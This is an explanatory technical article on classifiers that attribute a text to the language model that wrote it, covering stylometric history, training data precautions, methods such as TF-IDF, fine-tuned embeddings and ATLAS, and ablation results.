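# External classifiers that identify which language model wrote a text

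## What it means to attribute a text to a language model

Source attribution is the task of deciding, from a text alone, which language model produced it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Several companies now offer one to the public, so a machine-written email or essay could have come from any of a dozen or more models. The usual tool for attribution is a trained classifier, a separate program that learns from texts with known sources and then predicts the source of new ones.

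In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to five chat models of late 2024: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. In one example they print, the question was whether polar bears could move elsewhere if the Arctic changed too much. All five models answered that the bears mostly could not, and gave much the same reason, that they need sea ice to hunt seals. But the answers look quite different. Claude's is a single plain paragraph with three reasons numbered inside a sentence. ChatGPT's has five numbered points, each with a label in bold, and a last paragraph that opens "In conclusion". DeepSeek's is similar but has six points and ends with "In summary". Gemini's uses bullets instead of numbers. Grok's has six numbered points and then three bullets, one of them about hybrids of polar bears and grizzlies. A classifier trained on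 thousands of answers like these named the right model for 97.1% of new ones, compared with 20% for random guessing.

None of these features alone proves which model wrote a text. ChatGPT can write a plain paragraph, and Claude will use bold labels if asked. Attribution always relies on differences in how often the models do each thing unprompted.

### The task and its terms

The standard task is classification. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) defines it as learning a function that maps a text $X$ to one of the labels $0, 1, \ldots, k-1$, each standing for one of $k$ known generators. Accuracy is the share of test texts that the function labels correctly.

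An accuracy figure means little without its chance level, the accuracy of guessing without reading the text. With $k$ equally frequent candidates, chance is $1/k$, or 50% for two models and 20% for five. If the candidates are not equally frequent, always naming the most common one does better than $1/k$. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) worked with answers from five systems, one of which had supplied 31.5% of them, so the chance level was 31.5%. Sun and colleagues point out that if several models drew their answers from the same distribution, no classifier could tell them apart better than chance. Accuracy above chance is therefore evidence that the models write differently.

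Most published results come from closed-set tests, in which the true source is always one of the listed candidates and the classifier cannot answer "none of these". When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then gave the classifier Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT. In an open set, the true source may be missing from the list, so the classifier needs a way to abstain. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers on four model families and accepted an attribution only when all three agreed, because they considered naming the wrong model more harmful than naming none. The system abstained on about 1% of texts from the four families. It also abstained on 99.3% of texts from Phi-4 and 100% of those from Grok-1, two models outside the list. But it attributed 74.2% of texts from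 DeepSeek-R1, also unlisted, to OpenAI, which suggests that abstention can fail when an unlisted model writes like a listed one.

An attribution can name the laboratory (OpenAI, Google), the model family (GPT, Gemini), or the exact model, down to a dated release such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that represented ChatGPT in the polar bear example. Each laboratory usually corresponds to one family, but not always, since Google makes both Gemini and Gemma.

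*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as identifying the model family, including future versions. A text by GPT-6 should be labelled "GPT" even if the classifier was trained only on older releases. The paper's reason is that new versions come out too often to retrain a classifier for each one. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models in a family share a style. It reports slight but persistent differences between models in the frequency of certain words and grammatical forms, and a small version of Meta's LLaMA resembled one five times its size. Bitton and colleagues caution that a change in training can still make two models in the same family write differently.

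Żatuchin draws an even finer distinction by treating the deployed system as the source. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gets a different label when it has a search tool attached, because the tool may itself leave traces in the answer.

### Three neighbouring tasks

Telling AI text from human text is a different problem from attribution and has only two possible answers. A detector can correctly label a phishing email as machine-written, but an investigator still won't know which model wrote it. A test combines the two problems when it includes a human among the candidate authors.

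Source attribution relies on patterns in a model's writing that nobody put there on purpose. A watermark, by contrast, is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to the wording while the model is writing, so it exists only where the provider chose to use one. Bitton and colleagues note that small edits can damage a watermark and that it works less well on factual answers, which leave fewer wordings to choose from.

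Someone with access to a running model can identify it by sending it chosen queries. Żatuchin cites a tool called LLMmap, which recognises 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from the replies to eight such queries. Attribution, by contrast, relies on an existing text, written in reply to a prompt that the investigator did not choose and may never see.

### From disputed essays to neural text generators

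Methods for identifying who wrote a text are older than language models. Their best-known early success was with the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison both claimed the same twelve essays. The two men wrote in the same ornate style, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, so sentence length could not be used to tell them apart.

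Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, looked for words whose rate hardly depends on the subject. They distrusted words like "war", which is common in an essay on armies and rare in one on voting. They counted function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions) because their rates are much steadier. The word that best separated Hamilton from Madison was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

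A simplified version of Mosteller and Wallace's calculation uses only the word "upon". At their usual rates, Hamilton would use it an average of six times in a 2,000-word essay, and Madison a third of a time. If occurrences fall at random at a steady rate, the probability that such an essay doesn't contain the word is $e^{-6}$, about 0.25%, for Hamilton, and $e^{-1/3}$, about 72%, for Madison. The word's absence is therefore nearly 290 times as probable if Madison wrote the essay. Real authors vary their rates from one piece to the next, which makes the true ratio less extreme. Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this variation, combined the evidence from many words, and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed essays.

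In one of their analyses, they also chose and weighted the words using about half of the essays of known authorship and tested the result on the other half, because words that work best on one set of texts tend to do worse on the next. This precaution is now standard in serious attribution studies.

Burrows' Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in the early 2000s, turned the idea into a general measure of distance between styles. In 2004 Hoover, in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, described the recipe. Take the 150 most frequent words in a collection. For each word, express its frequency in a text as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average, so that a rarer word counts as much as "the". Delta is then the average gap between the z-scores of two texts $A$ and $B$:

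$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(A) - z_i(B) \right|$$

A small Delta means that two texts show similar writing habits. Burrows tried it on an open set of 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside his collection. Delta picked the right poet for 15 poems and correctly placed another 15 outside the collection. In Hoover's trial on American novels, Delta got 19 of 20 right with the best word lists, but it was better at suggesting the right author than at ruling out wrong ones, so open sets were already the harder case.

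Researchers used authorship attribution methods to study the style of text generated by neural networks before they used them to identify which network wrote a text. In *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution* (2017), Manjavacas and colleagues had networks generate Latin text and examined its style with these methods. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (2020), Uchendu, Le and colleagues treated the generators as candidate authors. They gave the headlines of about a thousand news articles to eight generators, including GPT-2 and Grover, a model built to write news. They set three problems: whether two texts came from the same method, whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and which of the generators wrote it.

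Some of those generators were easy to spot. Two of them, XLM and XLNet, wrote more than 400 words in four or five sentences on average, while the journalists used about 27 sentences for a similar length. Given a headline about Putin and Xi, the original GPT produced what reads like dialogue from a novel. Text from GPT-2, Grover and Facebook's FAIR model was closer to real news, and the classifiers made more mistakes on it.

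TuringBench, a public test set from 2021, enlarged the design. *Whodunit?* (2022), which used it for its experiments, describes 200,000 news articles by 20 authors, one human and 19 generators, all working from the same prompts. Like leaving out "war", the shared prompts help keep a classifier from learning which author tends to get which subject. TuringBench is now outdated because its generators predate the chat models that people use today. *DeTeCtive* (2024) records that they came from families such as GPT, Grover, CTRL and XLNet. Later benchmarks have added new subjects and other languages, and Ko and colleagues' 2026 benchmark adds new versions of the same family.

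The old method still works on newer models. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* applied Burrows' Delta to short stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 70B. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster while the human stories scattered, according to University College Cork's *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human*.

### Why a language model has a style

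Competing language models share the same basic design and learn from heavily overlapping data, including much of the public web, so it is not obvious that each should have its own style.

Language models have recognizable styles partly because of how they generate text. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling rule picks one. Often several options would work equally well, such as "for example" or "for instance", "In conclusion" or "In summary", a list or a paragraph. The model's probabilities then determine how often it produces each one. Because those probabilities stay the same once training ends, even a slight tendency toward one option recurs across the model's answers.

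Small differences in wording between models add up over a text. Suppose one model picks a certain wording 60% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time. A single choice shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.5. Over fifty such choices, a typical text by the first model has the wording 30 times and the alternative 20 times, so the odds in the first model's favour are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The real figure would be lower because real choices depend on one another. The sampling rule contributes very little. When Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that a single Llama model had produced under different sampling rules, their accuracy reached at most 59.6%, against a chance level of 50%.

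The leanings come from training, which has two main stages. First the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. Then the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, and often on ratings of its own attempts, to produce an instruction-tuned model. Both stages seem to contribute. Among four families of small open models, Sun and colleagues' classifier was 87.3% accurate on the base models and 96.3% accurate on the instruction-tuned ones, where chance is 25%. The comparison is a little rough because the two groups had different prompts and sampling settings.

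In the same paper, Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They also trained one base model, Qwen, on answers by Llama and, separately, on answers by Gemma. The two resulting models differed only in the answers they were trained on, and the classifier told them apart 98.9% of the time. At least for models this small, most of the recognisable style seems to come from the example answers in later training, with a smaller part from the first stage. One model can therefore pick up another's style by training on its outputs.

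### Two uses

The first use of attribution is to find out where a text came from. If a model has written something harmful, an investigator may want to identify the company that provides the model. Attributing many texts could help estimate how much people use each model without relying on the companies' own reports. Attribution can also help uncover distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Some developers forbid this in their terms of use, and similarities between the student's writing and the teacher's may reveal it.

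Classifiers can also measure whether texts contain clues to their source. This helps researchers interpret studies of whether a language model can recognise its own writing, since a model may fail either because it missed the clues or because there were none. If a trained classifier can identify the source of the same texts with high accuracy, the clues were present. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the clues were absent, because a better classifier might still find some.

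## Collecting texts and training a classifier

A classifier learns whatever separates the labelled groups in its training data, which may not be style. If every ChatGPT text were a recipe and every Claude text a news story, a classifier could score 100% from the topic alone. Researchers therefore put much of the care in an attribution study into collecting the texts.

### Collecting comparable texts

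The basic precaution is to give every model the same prompts. Sun and colleagues took theirs from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues and instructions. They gathered 11,000 texts per model, using 10,000 for training and holding out 1,000 for validation, to test the classifier on texts it had not seen. Base models do not reliably answer requests, so the researchers gave them passages to continue from FineWeb, a collection of web text. With five chat models, the validation set holds 5,000 texts, which gives an accuracy near 97% a sampling error of about half a percentage point either way.

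Ko and colleagues controlled their texts more tightly. They began with human writing, such as news articles and product reviews, and kept only a few facts about each piece, for example the headline, or the product and its star rating. Five models then wrote new texts from those facts under one fixed instruction, which required 90 to 220 words of continuous prose with no title, list, formatting or opening remark, and with every name and figure invented. Each model had up to three attempts at a prompt. If any model still failed the length check, Ko and colleagues dropped the prompt for all five, which removed only 48 of 30,000 training prompts.

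Length needs this attention because it is an easy clue. A classifier that has learned to label long texts as Claude's will fail on Claude's short answers. Even with the length check, Mistral's texts averaged 162 words and Claude's 199. Only about one Claude text in twenty had fewer than 180 words, so a 130-word text was unlikely to be Claude's, whatever its wording.

Researchers can also reasonably leave length uncontrolled, since an investigator will usually see texts at their natural length. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave open-ended prompts to models from eight families and treated answer length as a feature of style. Either choice is defensible, but it affects what the accuracy measures. Sun and colleagues' main result includes whatever their classifier gained from bold labels and long lists, whereas Ko and colleagues' instruction ruled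 most of that out, so the two studies' percentages are not quite comparable.

Some texts reveal which model wrote them. A model may write that Google trained it, or mention its own name while declining a request. Such statements are useful evidence for an investigator, though they are easy to fake. In a study of style, they let a classifier identify the model without learning its style, so researchers usually search for the names of models and companies and remove the texts that contain them. It is best to remove the other models' answers to the same prompts too, so that the groups still cover the same subjects. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, notes that Gemini models may identify themselves as Google-trained even when the prompt hides every model's identity, and counts this among their fingerprints. This can't have helped the trained classifier much in that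 study, because it recognised Gemini less reliably than any other named family.

Labelling the texts usually takes no extra work, because whoever sends the prompt knows which model answered. Dietrich instead showed Claude some labelled examples and used its guesses as the training labels for four known families. Those guesses were 99.6% correct, so they did little harm. With a weaker labeller, the classifier would learn the labeller's mistakes along with the models' styles.

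### Keeping each prompt on one side

Researchers then divide the texts into a training set and a test set. Splitting them at random is a mistake if a model has answered the same prompt more than once, because its answers are often nearly identical. One answer can land in the training set and another in the test set, and the classifier can then succeed by matching near-copies.

Dietrich's study had each model analyse 55 political statements, five times each. One statement was that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without eliminating many jobs. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral each had their own class, and texts by two open models formed a fifth, "unknown". That gave 1,375 texts for training and validation. As the classifier, Dietrich trained T5-base, a fairly small language model, to output the name of the source.

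Dietrich split these texts into training and test sets in two ways. In the run-disjoint split, different answers by one model to the same statement could appear in both sets. The statement-disjoint split kept all answers to a statement in the same set. For this split, Dietrich used cross-validation, dividing the statements into five groups of eleven, called folds, then training on four and testing on the fifth until each fold had served as the test set.

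Dietrich confirmed the near-copies by measuring the overlap in vocabulary between pairs of texts, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Two answers by one model to the same statement averaged 0.589. Two answers by one model to different statements averaged 0.104, hardly more than the 0.082 for texts by different models. Vocabulary overlap therefore depended far more on the subject of a text than on which model wrote it. The distance from a test text to its nearest training text averaged 0.366 in the run-disjoint split and 0.767 in the statement-disjoint split.

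The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. With about 220 training texts, the run-disjoint split gave 0.941 and the statement-disjoint split 0.866, so the careless run-disjoint split understated the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half. With about 440 training texts, the two splits gave 0.979 and 0.977, and the gap stayed small as more texts were added.

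Dietrich takes the small gap at larger sizes as a sign that the classifier had learned style and no longer relied on near-copies. That seems right for this material, where the fingerprints were strong and the texts all followed one format. With other material, 440 texts may not be enough to make every split safe. When the candidates are harder to tell apart, there is less style to learn, and matching near-copies would probably still help the classifier at larger sizes.

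Newer studies mostly split by prompt. Ko and colleagues put all texts from the same headline or product on the same side of the split. Modarres and colleagues did the same with their 799 prompts, and kept edited and paraphrased versions of an answer in the same fold as the original. Sun and colleagues do not state how they split their prompts, but they seem to have taken one answer per prompt from each model, so near-copies by the same model should be rare. Answers by different models to the same prompt could still end up on opposite sides. Their shared vocabulary would then point the classifier to the wrong model, which would lower the accuracy if it had any effect.

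### Counting words and characters

The simplest classifiers ignore word order almost entirely and count n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words or characters. Raw counts would give most of the weight to words that every text contains. TF-IDF corrects for this by multiplying the frequency of a word $w$ in a text $d$ by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer across the collection:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d)\times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

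Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the word's frequency in the text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. In a collection of 50,000 texts, a word that occurs in 5,000 of them gets the factor $\log 10$, about 2.3, and a word that occurs in all of them gets zero. This weighting discounts very common words such as "upon" and "the", which older stylometry relied on. The usual software adds one to the logarithm so that common words keep some weight.

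Logistic regression then turns these numbers into a prediction. For each candidate model $k$ it learns a weight $w_{k,i}$ for every n-gram $i$ and a starting value $b_k$. It adds up the weighted TF-IDF values $x_i$ of a text and converts the totals into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\,x_i\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(b_j + \sum_i w_{j,i}\,x_i\right)}$$

During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the true sources get high probabilities.

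An example with invented numbers shows how such clues combine. Suppose "certainly" occurs in 30% of model A's answers and 3% of model B's, while "according to" occurs in 5% of A's and 25% of B's. A new text contains "certainly" but not "according to". The first clue is ten times as probable if A wrote the text. The absence of the second has a probability of 95% for A and 75% for B, which adds a factor of 1.27. If the two models are equally likely to begin with, and the two clues are independent within each model's answers, the odds are

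$$\frac{0.30}{0.03}\times\frac{0.95}{0.75} \approx 12.7$$

to 1 for A, a probability of about 93%. On a logarithmic scale the factors become a sum, 2.30 + 0.24, and that is why a method that only adds up weights can do this job.

With the same invented rates, about two thirds of A's answers and nearly three quarters of B's contain neither phrase. The odds for those texts are 1.1 to 1 for B, which is too close to even to be useful. A practical classifier therefore needs thousands of n-grams, so that nearly every text contains some that help identify the model. Real clues also overlap, as when a model tends to write "certainly" and "here's" together. Logistic regression allows for this by fitting all its weights at once, which splits the weight between phrases that occur together.

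Sun and colleagues stripped punctuation and formatting from the texts, then trained such a classifier on single words and two-word phrases. It named the right source for 85.5% of texts by the five chat models and 83.7% of texts by four small instruction-tuned ones. Their best neural classifier reached 95.1% and 93.8% on the same stripped text, making about a third as many mistakes on the chat models.

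Classifiers can also use character n-grams, here runs of three to five characters. These may capture a word ending, punctuation with the letters around it, or a fragment shared by several related words. Modarres and colleagues combined them with single words and two-word phrases, and logistic regression reached 80.1% accuracy among eight families, where chance is 12.5%. That is a good result for about 640 training texts per model, a small fraction of what Sun and colleagues used.

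### Counting grammatical patterns

Word counts reflect subject as well as style. A classifier trained on answers about cooking learns which model uses the word "drizzle" most, which won't help with answers about tax. One way to reduce this problem is to replace each word with its part of speech, so that "The bears hunt the seals" and "The committee rejected the proposal" both become article, noun, verb, article, noun. This removes most of the subject matter but still shows roughly how a model builds sentences.

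McGovern and colleagues counted runs of two to four such tags, as well as word and character n-grams. They used gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Unlike logistic regression, it can use a feature that matters only in combination with another. But other standard classifiers, including logistic regression, did about as well in the first experiments, which suggests that the features matter more than the algorithm.

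Their classifier reached an average F1 of 0.940 on texts by humans, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, and 0.911 on essays by humans, ChatGPT and Claude. Each test had only three possible sources, one of them human, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from tests among five or eight models. The texts were also fairly long, about 300 to 500 words.

Grammar alone seems to reveal less about which model wrote a text than vocabulary does. In Modarres and colleagues' comparison, part-of-speech patterns, together with measures such as vocabulary diversity, gave 60.7% accuracy among the eight families, about 19 points below word and character n-grams. Combining all the features raised accuracy only to 81.4%, so most of what the grammatical features caught must already have been present in the word and character counts.

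### Fine-tuning an embedding model

N-gram methods treat "certainly" and "of course" as unrelated symbols. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can feed these lists directly to logistic regression. Modarres and colleagues did this with a commercial embedding model from OpenAI and got 66.0% among eight families, which was worse than counting words.

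A second experiment suggests why. For each prompt, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted this average from each answer's embedding. This removed most of what the answers had in common, mainly their subject, and accuracy rose to 83.8%. The original embeddings had contained a good deal of information about the source, but differences between subjects had obscured it. An investigator can't normally use this method because it requires every candidate model's answer to the same prompt.

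Fine-tuning is a more practical solution. It continues training the embedding model on labelled texts, so that the embeddings come to reflect the source and depend less on the subject. Sun and colleagues added one layer that converts a text's embedding into a score for each candidate. They trained the embedding model and the new layer together on the first 512 tokens of each text, in three passes over the data. They minimised the cross-entropy, $-\log P(\text{true source})$, which is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong.

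Sun and colleagues' best embedding model was LLM2vec, a converted language model. Adjusting all its weights would take a lot of computation, so they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small correction, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. In the setting they chose, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain only 128,000 numbers.

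This classifier reached 97.1% accuracy on the five chat models. When it chose between only two of them, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek. The base models of Llama and Qwen were the hardest pair from different families to distinguish, at 81.7%.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test with older embedding models, retraining all the weights of each. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

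| Embedding model | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (2018) | 90.8 | 91.0 | 69.8 |
| BERT (2018) | 91.1 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| T5 (2020) | 90.5 | 89.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 92.1 | 92.3 | 80.2 |
| LLM2vec (2024) | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Chance level | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Even with ELMo, an embedding model older than any of the models to be identified, the classifier got nine in ten chat texts right. The choice of embedding model matters much more for base models, where accuracy differs by 21 points between BERT and LLM2vec. The differences between base models are less obvious, and detecting them apparently takes a stronger embedding model.

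### Contrastive training and unanimous votes

Contrastive training uses the labels differently. Instead of learning a score for each model, it moves texts around in the space of embeddings until those from the same source lie close together and those from different sources lie apart. A common version works with triplets: a text $a$, another text $p$ from the same source, and a text $n$ from a different source. With $d$ as the distance between two embeddings and $m$ as a chosen margin, the loss for one triplet is

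$$\max\left(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\right)$$

The training loss drops to zero once a text is at least $m$ farther from a text by another source than from a text by the same source. To classify a new text, the program compares its position with those of the training texts. OTBDetector, a method from 2025, picks the source whose texts have the nearest average position. DeTeCtive takes a majority vote among the ten nearest training texts. In principle, one can easily add a candidate model without retraining by putting its texts into the collection.

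DeTeCtive and OTBDetector are more complex than Sun and colleagues' recipe but do no better on ordinary test texts. Ko and colleagues ran all three on the same five families with the same underlying embedding model. DeTeCtive scored 99.51%, OTBDetector 99.50% and the simpler recipe 99.56%.

Several classifiers can also vote on the answer. Bitton and colleagues, who work at Copyleaks, a company that sells detection software, tested a unanimous vote of three classifiers on 200,000 texts, 50,000 from each of four model families. Individually, the classifiers made 3,100, 1,294 and 4,701 mistakes. They agreed on a wrong answer for only 234 texts, but the vote gave no answer for 2,113.

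The reason for such a vote is that three classifiers with different designs and training texts should make different mistakes. If their mistakes were fully independent, all three would be wrong together on fewer than one of the 200,000 texts, but they were all wrong on at least 234. Some texts by one model evidently look like another model's work, and adding more classifiers to the vote won't correct those errors.

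### Comparing likelihoods: ATLAS

A language model can assign a probability to every token of a text, even one it didn't write. Several older attribution methods use these probabilities to measure how predictable a text is to models unrelated to its source, then train a small classifier on the resulting statistics. In Ko and colleagues' tests on five model families, where chance is 20%, one such statistic alone gave about 44% accuracy, and a method called Sniffer, which compares a text's predictability under four models, gave 76%. A few predictability statistics evidently don't capture enough of a text's style to identify its source reliably.

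ATLAS, which Ko and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also uses likelihood but first trains an imitator for each candidate family. One imitator learns to predict GPT's texts, another Claude's, and so on. ATLAS then attributes a new text to the family whose imitator gives it the highest likelihood. The imitators are not trained to tell the families apart, since a training text's label only determines which imitator learns from it.

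Five complete language models would be expensive, so the imitators share nearly everything. Underneath is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, which stay fixed. Each family $k$ adds two things of its own. One is a learned embedding $e_k$, which goes in front of the text like an extra word. The other is a LoRA correction to the weights that the model uses to relate tokens to one another:

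$$W_k = W + B_k A$$

The matrix $A$ is common to all families and $B_k$ belongs to family $k$ alone. Training adjusts about 25 million numbers in total, a third of one percent of the model. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_n$ from family $k$, it minimises the average surprise $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ell_{k,t}$, where

$$\ell_{k,t} = \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}, e_k, B_k)$$

is the log-probability that imitator $k$ gives to token $t$ after seeing the tokens before it.

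The natural way to attribute a new text is to add up these log-probabilities for each imitator and choose the highest total. Ko and colleagues found this fragile, because one very unlikely token can outweigh all the others. An unusual name might do it, or a phrase that a newer version of a model has picked up. Their remedy is to compare the imitators at each token and to limit how much any token can count. The score of family $k$ at token $t$ is

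$$r_{k,t}^{(T)} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\neq k}\max\left(0,\; \ell_{j,t}-\ell_{k,t}\right)\right)$$

If imitator $k$ gives the token the highest probability of all, every term in the sum is zero and the score is 1. Being far ahead earns nothing more than being just ahead. For each rival that does better, the score shrinks, but it can never fall below zero. The number $T$, called a temperature, sets how harshly the formula treats a deficit: at a high temperature, even a large one costs little. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over four temperatures,

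$$R_k = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{T\in\{1,2,4,8\}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_{k,t}^{(T)}$$

and names the family with the highest $R_k$.

Here is a small case, again with invented numbers. There are two families, A and B, and a text of four tokens. Differences in log-probability are in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Three tokens favour A by 1 nat each, and the fourth favours B by 4 nats. The totals favour B, by 4 to 3. The clipped scores favour A. At temperature 1, A gets 1 for each of the first three tokens and $e^{-4}\approx 0.02$ for the last, an average of 0.75. B gets $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ three times and then 1, an average of 0.53. The other temperatures work the same way:

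| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Score of B | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

The order reverses at temperature 8 because $e^{-x}$ is close to $1-x$ for small $x$, so at high temperatures the score depends almost directly on the size of each deficit. With two candidates, that amounts to comparing the totals. At low temperatures, the score is close to a count of the tokens each family wins. Averaging over the four temperatures is a compromise between these two methods.

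A single token that strongly favours one model can still decide the result when scores are averaged over the four temperatures. Suppose the first three tokens favour A by only half a nat each and the fourth favours B by 3 nats. A scores higher at temperature 1, by 0.76 to 0.70, but B's average over the four temperatures is slightly higher, at 0.85 to A's 0.84.

ATLAS's design makes little difference on texts like those in the training data. ATLAS reached 99.72% accuracy on such texts, against 99.56% for Sun and colleagues' method, and replacing its clipped scores with plain averages of log-probability changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. The design helps more when the test texts come from newer versions of the models, where clipping alone added about five points.

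### Cost, data and readability

Counting words takes by far the least computing power, and an ordinary laptop can train a classifier on TF-IDF features. For the related task of telling human from machine text, Northeastern University (2025) describes a tool that uses 68 stylistic features and, according to one of its developers, needs 20 to 100 times less computing power than detectors built on large neural networks. People can also train it on their own machine, without sending confidential texts to a company. Dietrich's T5 classifier has 220 million weights and ran on a single older gaming graphics card. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on four data-centre processors, and it has to run every text through the model once for each candidate family. A version with half a billion weights still got 98.3% on familiar kinds of text, so easy cases don't need the larger model.

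Training texts cost money too, because the companies charge for every answer. With only 10 training texts, Sun and colleagues' neural classifier reached 40.3% accuracy on the four instruction-tuned models. Chance is 25% with four candidates, although the paper gives it as 20%. Accuracy rose with more texts and levelled off at about 10,000. McGovern and colleagues' n-gram classifier stopped improving earlier, at 5,000 texts per class. Ko and colleagues trained several methods on sets of different sizes, and the next table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, on new texts of the same kind as the training texts.

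| Training texts per family | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned embedding, one added layer | 95.4 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| DeTeCtive | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| OTBDetector | 48.6 | 81.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| ATLAS | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

With 30,000 texts per family, the choice of method hardly matters. With 1,000, ATLAS makes just over a third as many errors as the next-best method in the table, and OTBDetector misclassifies half of the texts. ATLAS may do better because its imitators learn from every token, so a 200-word text gives them a couple of hundred training signals, while a classifier that predicts the source directly gets only one label per text.

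More elaborate methods do not always work better. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) studies chatbots that an investigator can question, and compares TF-IDF features combined with punctuation counts and reply lengths against a four-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned as a classifier. It concludes that n-grams, stylistic features and embedding models were more promising than fine-tuning a large general-purpose model.

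The strongest argument for the simple methods is that people can interpret them. Logistic regression has one weight per phrase and model, so sorting the weights gives a list of the phrases that count most for each source. An investigator can check that list for nonsense, such as a product name that happened to appear in one model's answers, and can explain the result to somebody who has never trained a classifier, which matters in forensic work. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six recent models imitate the style of individual Amazon reviewers. Their source attribution experiments supported the view that the models kept their own preferences for words and phrases, and that is easier to check against a list of words than against an embedding.

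A fine-tuned embedding model has no such list. Its decision depends on millions of weights, none of which stands for a phrase, so researchers have to work out what it relies on by changing the texts and measuring how the accuracy changes. ATLAS is partly interpretable because it scores every token separately. The scores show which words in a text counted for Claude and which for GPT, but not why.

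## Which features of the writing identify a model

To find out what a classifier relies on, researchers remove one kind of clue from the texts and measure how accurate the classifier still is. They may delete the punctuation, for example, or have another language model reword every sentence. They can also remove everything except one kind of clue.

A clue has to be tested both on its own and by removing it, because clues overlap and removing a strong one may barely lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues reduced the answers of five chat models to bare formatting, with no words left, a classifier still named the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But when they removed the formatting and punctuation and kept the words, accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, because the words also identify the model.

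A feature can have a large weight in a classifier and still matter little for its accuracy. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 measures of style to tell machine-written text from human text. To test a measure, they shuffled its values among the training texts, so that it was no longer related to who wrote them, and trained the classifier again. Shuffling had little effect on accuracy for several measures with large weights, probably because other measures supplied the same information.

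Sun and colleagues retrained their classifier on the altered texts, so their figures measure how much identifying information those texts still contain. A classifier trained only on the original texts might fail on altered ones simply because they look unlike its training data. But retraining makes the figures optimistic for an investigator, who may have a single paraphrased text and rarely has thousands of training texts from the same paraphraser.

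The table gives Sun and colleagues' results in percent. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did the paraphrasing, translating and summarising.

| Version of the text | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
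| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
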